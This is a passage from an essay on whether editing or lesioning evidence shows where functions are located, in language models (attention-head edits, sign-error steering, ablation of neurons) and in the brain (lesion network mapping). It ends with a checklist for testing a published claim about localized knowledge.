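Later work mostly supports the view that editing tests something other than location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by choosing the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones and shifting those outputs in a fixed direction. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of shift worked much better on these 16 heads than on random ones, which seemed to support the proposed location.

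When they then trained the best possible edit for whichever heads they had selected, the advantage disappeared. Edits to 16 random heads were often as good as edits to the chosen 16, and about as good as fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were enough on their own. None of those five was among the heads that detected truth well.

I think this is because a trained edit brings the new behaviour with it. When a hamster with a 24-hour clock received a 20-hour graft, the new rhythm could only have come from the graft. Here, the truthfulness comes from training on truthful answers, and the head is only where the edit enters the model. A successful edit is therefore better evidence of location when it is too simple to contain the behaviour it produces.

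Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used a simpler edit of this kind to study mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In all five models they tested, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a single "sign" direction from the residual stream. This corrected 13 of 14 new errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B but changed almost nothing in Phi-4, although the sign was at least as easy to locate there.

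Phi-4 spreads the work over about 15 layers and favours the sign it writes by a wide margin, typically 17.8 logits. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the location of a model's decision doesn't indicate how easily the decision can be overturned. As in Yavuz's experiments, an edit's success depends partly on the size of the lead it has to overcome, so a failed edit is weak evidence against a proposed location.

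Knowing a location sometimes helps in choosing which layers to train. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested this by training models to avoid mistakes that people had corrected. In a Qwen model, training only the layers identified by earlier experiments worked nearly as well as training more widely, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. But two rules for predicting when local editing would succeed failed on other model families.

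The same function can also be concentrated in one case and spread out in another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a model that updates a stored state step by step. Under one set of rules, cutting a single attention connection removed 94 per cent of the effect of editing that state. Restoring that connection brought the effect back, cutting matched connections did little, and the result held on separate data. Under another set of rules, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent of the effect.

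### Scattered lesions and a shared network

Wang and Veitch's random heads show why a proposed location needs comparing with chance. The same issue has become a dispute in neurology, over a method for symptoms that seem to have no location. Patients with the same symptom may have lesions in quite different parts of the brain. In 2015 Aaron Boes and colleagues proposed lesion network mapping, which looks for an area that all the lesions are connected to:

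1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. Use scans of healthy people to find the areas whose activity rises or falls with activity at the lesioned spot.
3. Overlay the resulting maps and look for areas that nearly all of them share.

Researchers first tried lesion network mapping on peduncular hallucinosis, in which damage deep in the brain causes vivid visual hallucinations. The lesions of 23 patients hardly overlapped, but 22 of them were connected to the same region of visual cortex. Other researchers have since used the method to study conditions including depression and addiction, as well as free will.

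In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the maps largely reflect how the brain is connected in general. The reason lies in the second step, which uses the same sort of healthy scans whatever the symptom:

- value of an area on the map = average connectivity between that area and each patient's lesion

The symptom affects an area's average connectivity with the lesion sites only through the positions of the lesions. If the lesions are widely scattered, this average approaches the area's typical connectivity with the whole brain, which is the same for every symptom. Suppose a hub has a connectivity of 0.6 with each of four areas, A, B, C and D. One symptom follows lesions in A and C, and an unrelated symptom follows lesions in B and D. The hub's average is 0.6 for both, so two research teams could each report finding the network behind their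 symptom.

Defenders of the method can reply that a good study also maps lesions that do not cause the symptom. In the example, subtracting one group's map from the other's gives the hub a score of zero. Boes and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2015 and found that the connection to visual cortex was much more typical of their patients than of people with other lesions deep in the brain. In 2022, Juho Joutsa and colleagues studied 129 smokers with brain damage, 34 of whom had lost their addiction, and compared the lesions that ended it with those that did not. Such comparisons answer the objection to simple overlays, provided the two groups' lesions are similar in size and cause.

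Defenders also cite evidence from treatment. Shan Siddiqi and colleagues reported in 2021 that lesions linked to depression and the sites where brain stimulation relieves it mapped to a similar circuit. This agreement is encouraging, but the two maps are less independent than they look, because both rely on connectivity in healthy people and could share a bias towards hubs.

Predicting the symptoms of new patients is a harder test. In 2020 Alessandro Salvalaggio and colleagues tried to predict the deficits of 132 stroke patients. Functional connections estimated from scans of healthy people explained at most 18 per cent of the variation in most deficits, while the position of the lesion explained up to 58 per cent. A particular symptom may still depend on a network, but a proposed map of that network should predict who has the symptom better than the position of the lesion does.

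### Checking a published claim

Goodfire's published demonstration is good evidence on the first two questions below. Showing that 18 neurons hold the model's knowledge that Scar is the answer would also require evidence on the others.

1. **What did the experiment change?** Removing the neurons changed the answer, so they make a difference to it. That is a smaller claim than saying that they hold the knowledge.
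2. **Does similar damage elsewhere do the same?** Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 91 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the chosen ones.
3. **Does the damage spare other abilities?** Remove the same neurons while the model answers unrelated riddles that are equally hard. If it fails those too, the neurons may support two-step reasoning in general.
4. **What replaced the missing outputs?** Yavuz notes that Goodfire's public account doesn't say how it removed the neurons. If outputs from another riddle do no harm, the neurons probably supply a steady level, like those in the capital-city experiment.
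5. **Would other neurons do?** Test smaller subsets, then search for a separate group with the same effect, and report how large a lead "Scar" had to begin with.
6. **Can the location predict a new answer?** Copy the neurons' outputs from a riddle whose answer is "Jafar". If they carry the villain's name, the model should now say "Jafar". If it says "Simba" again, the neurons probably matter for getting from the hero to the villain, and the name comes from somewhere else.
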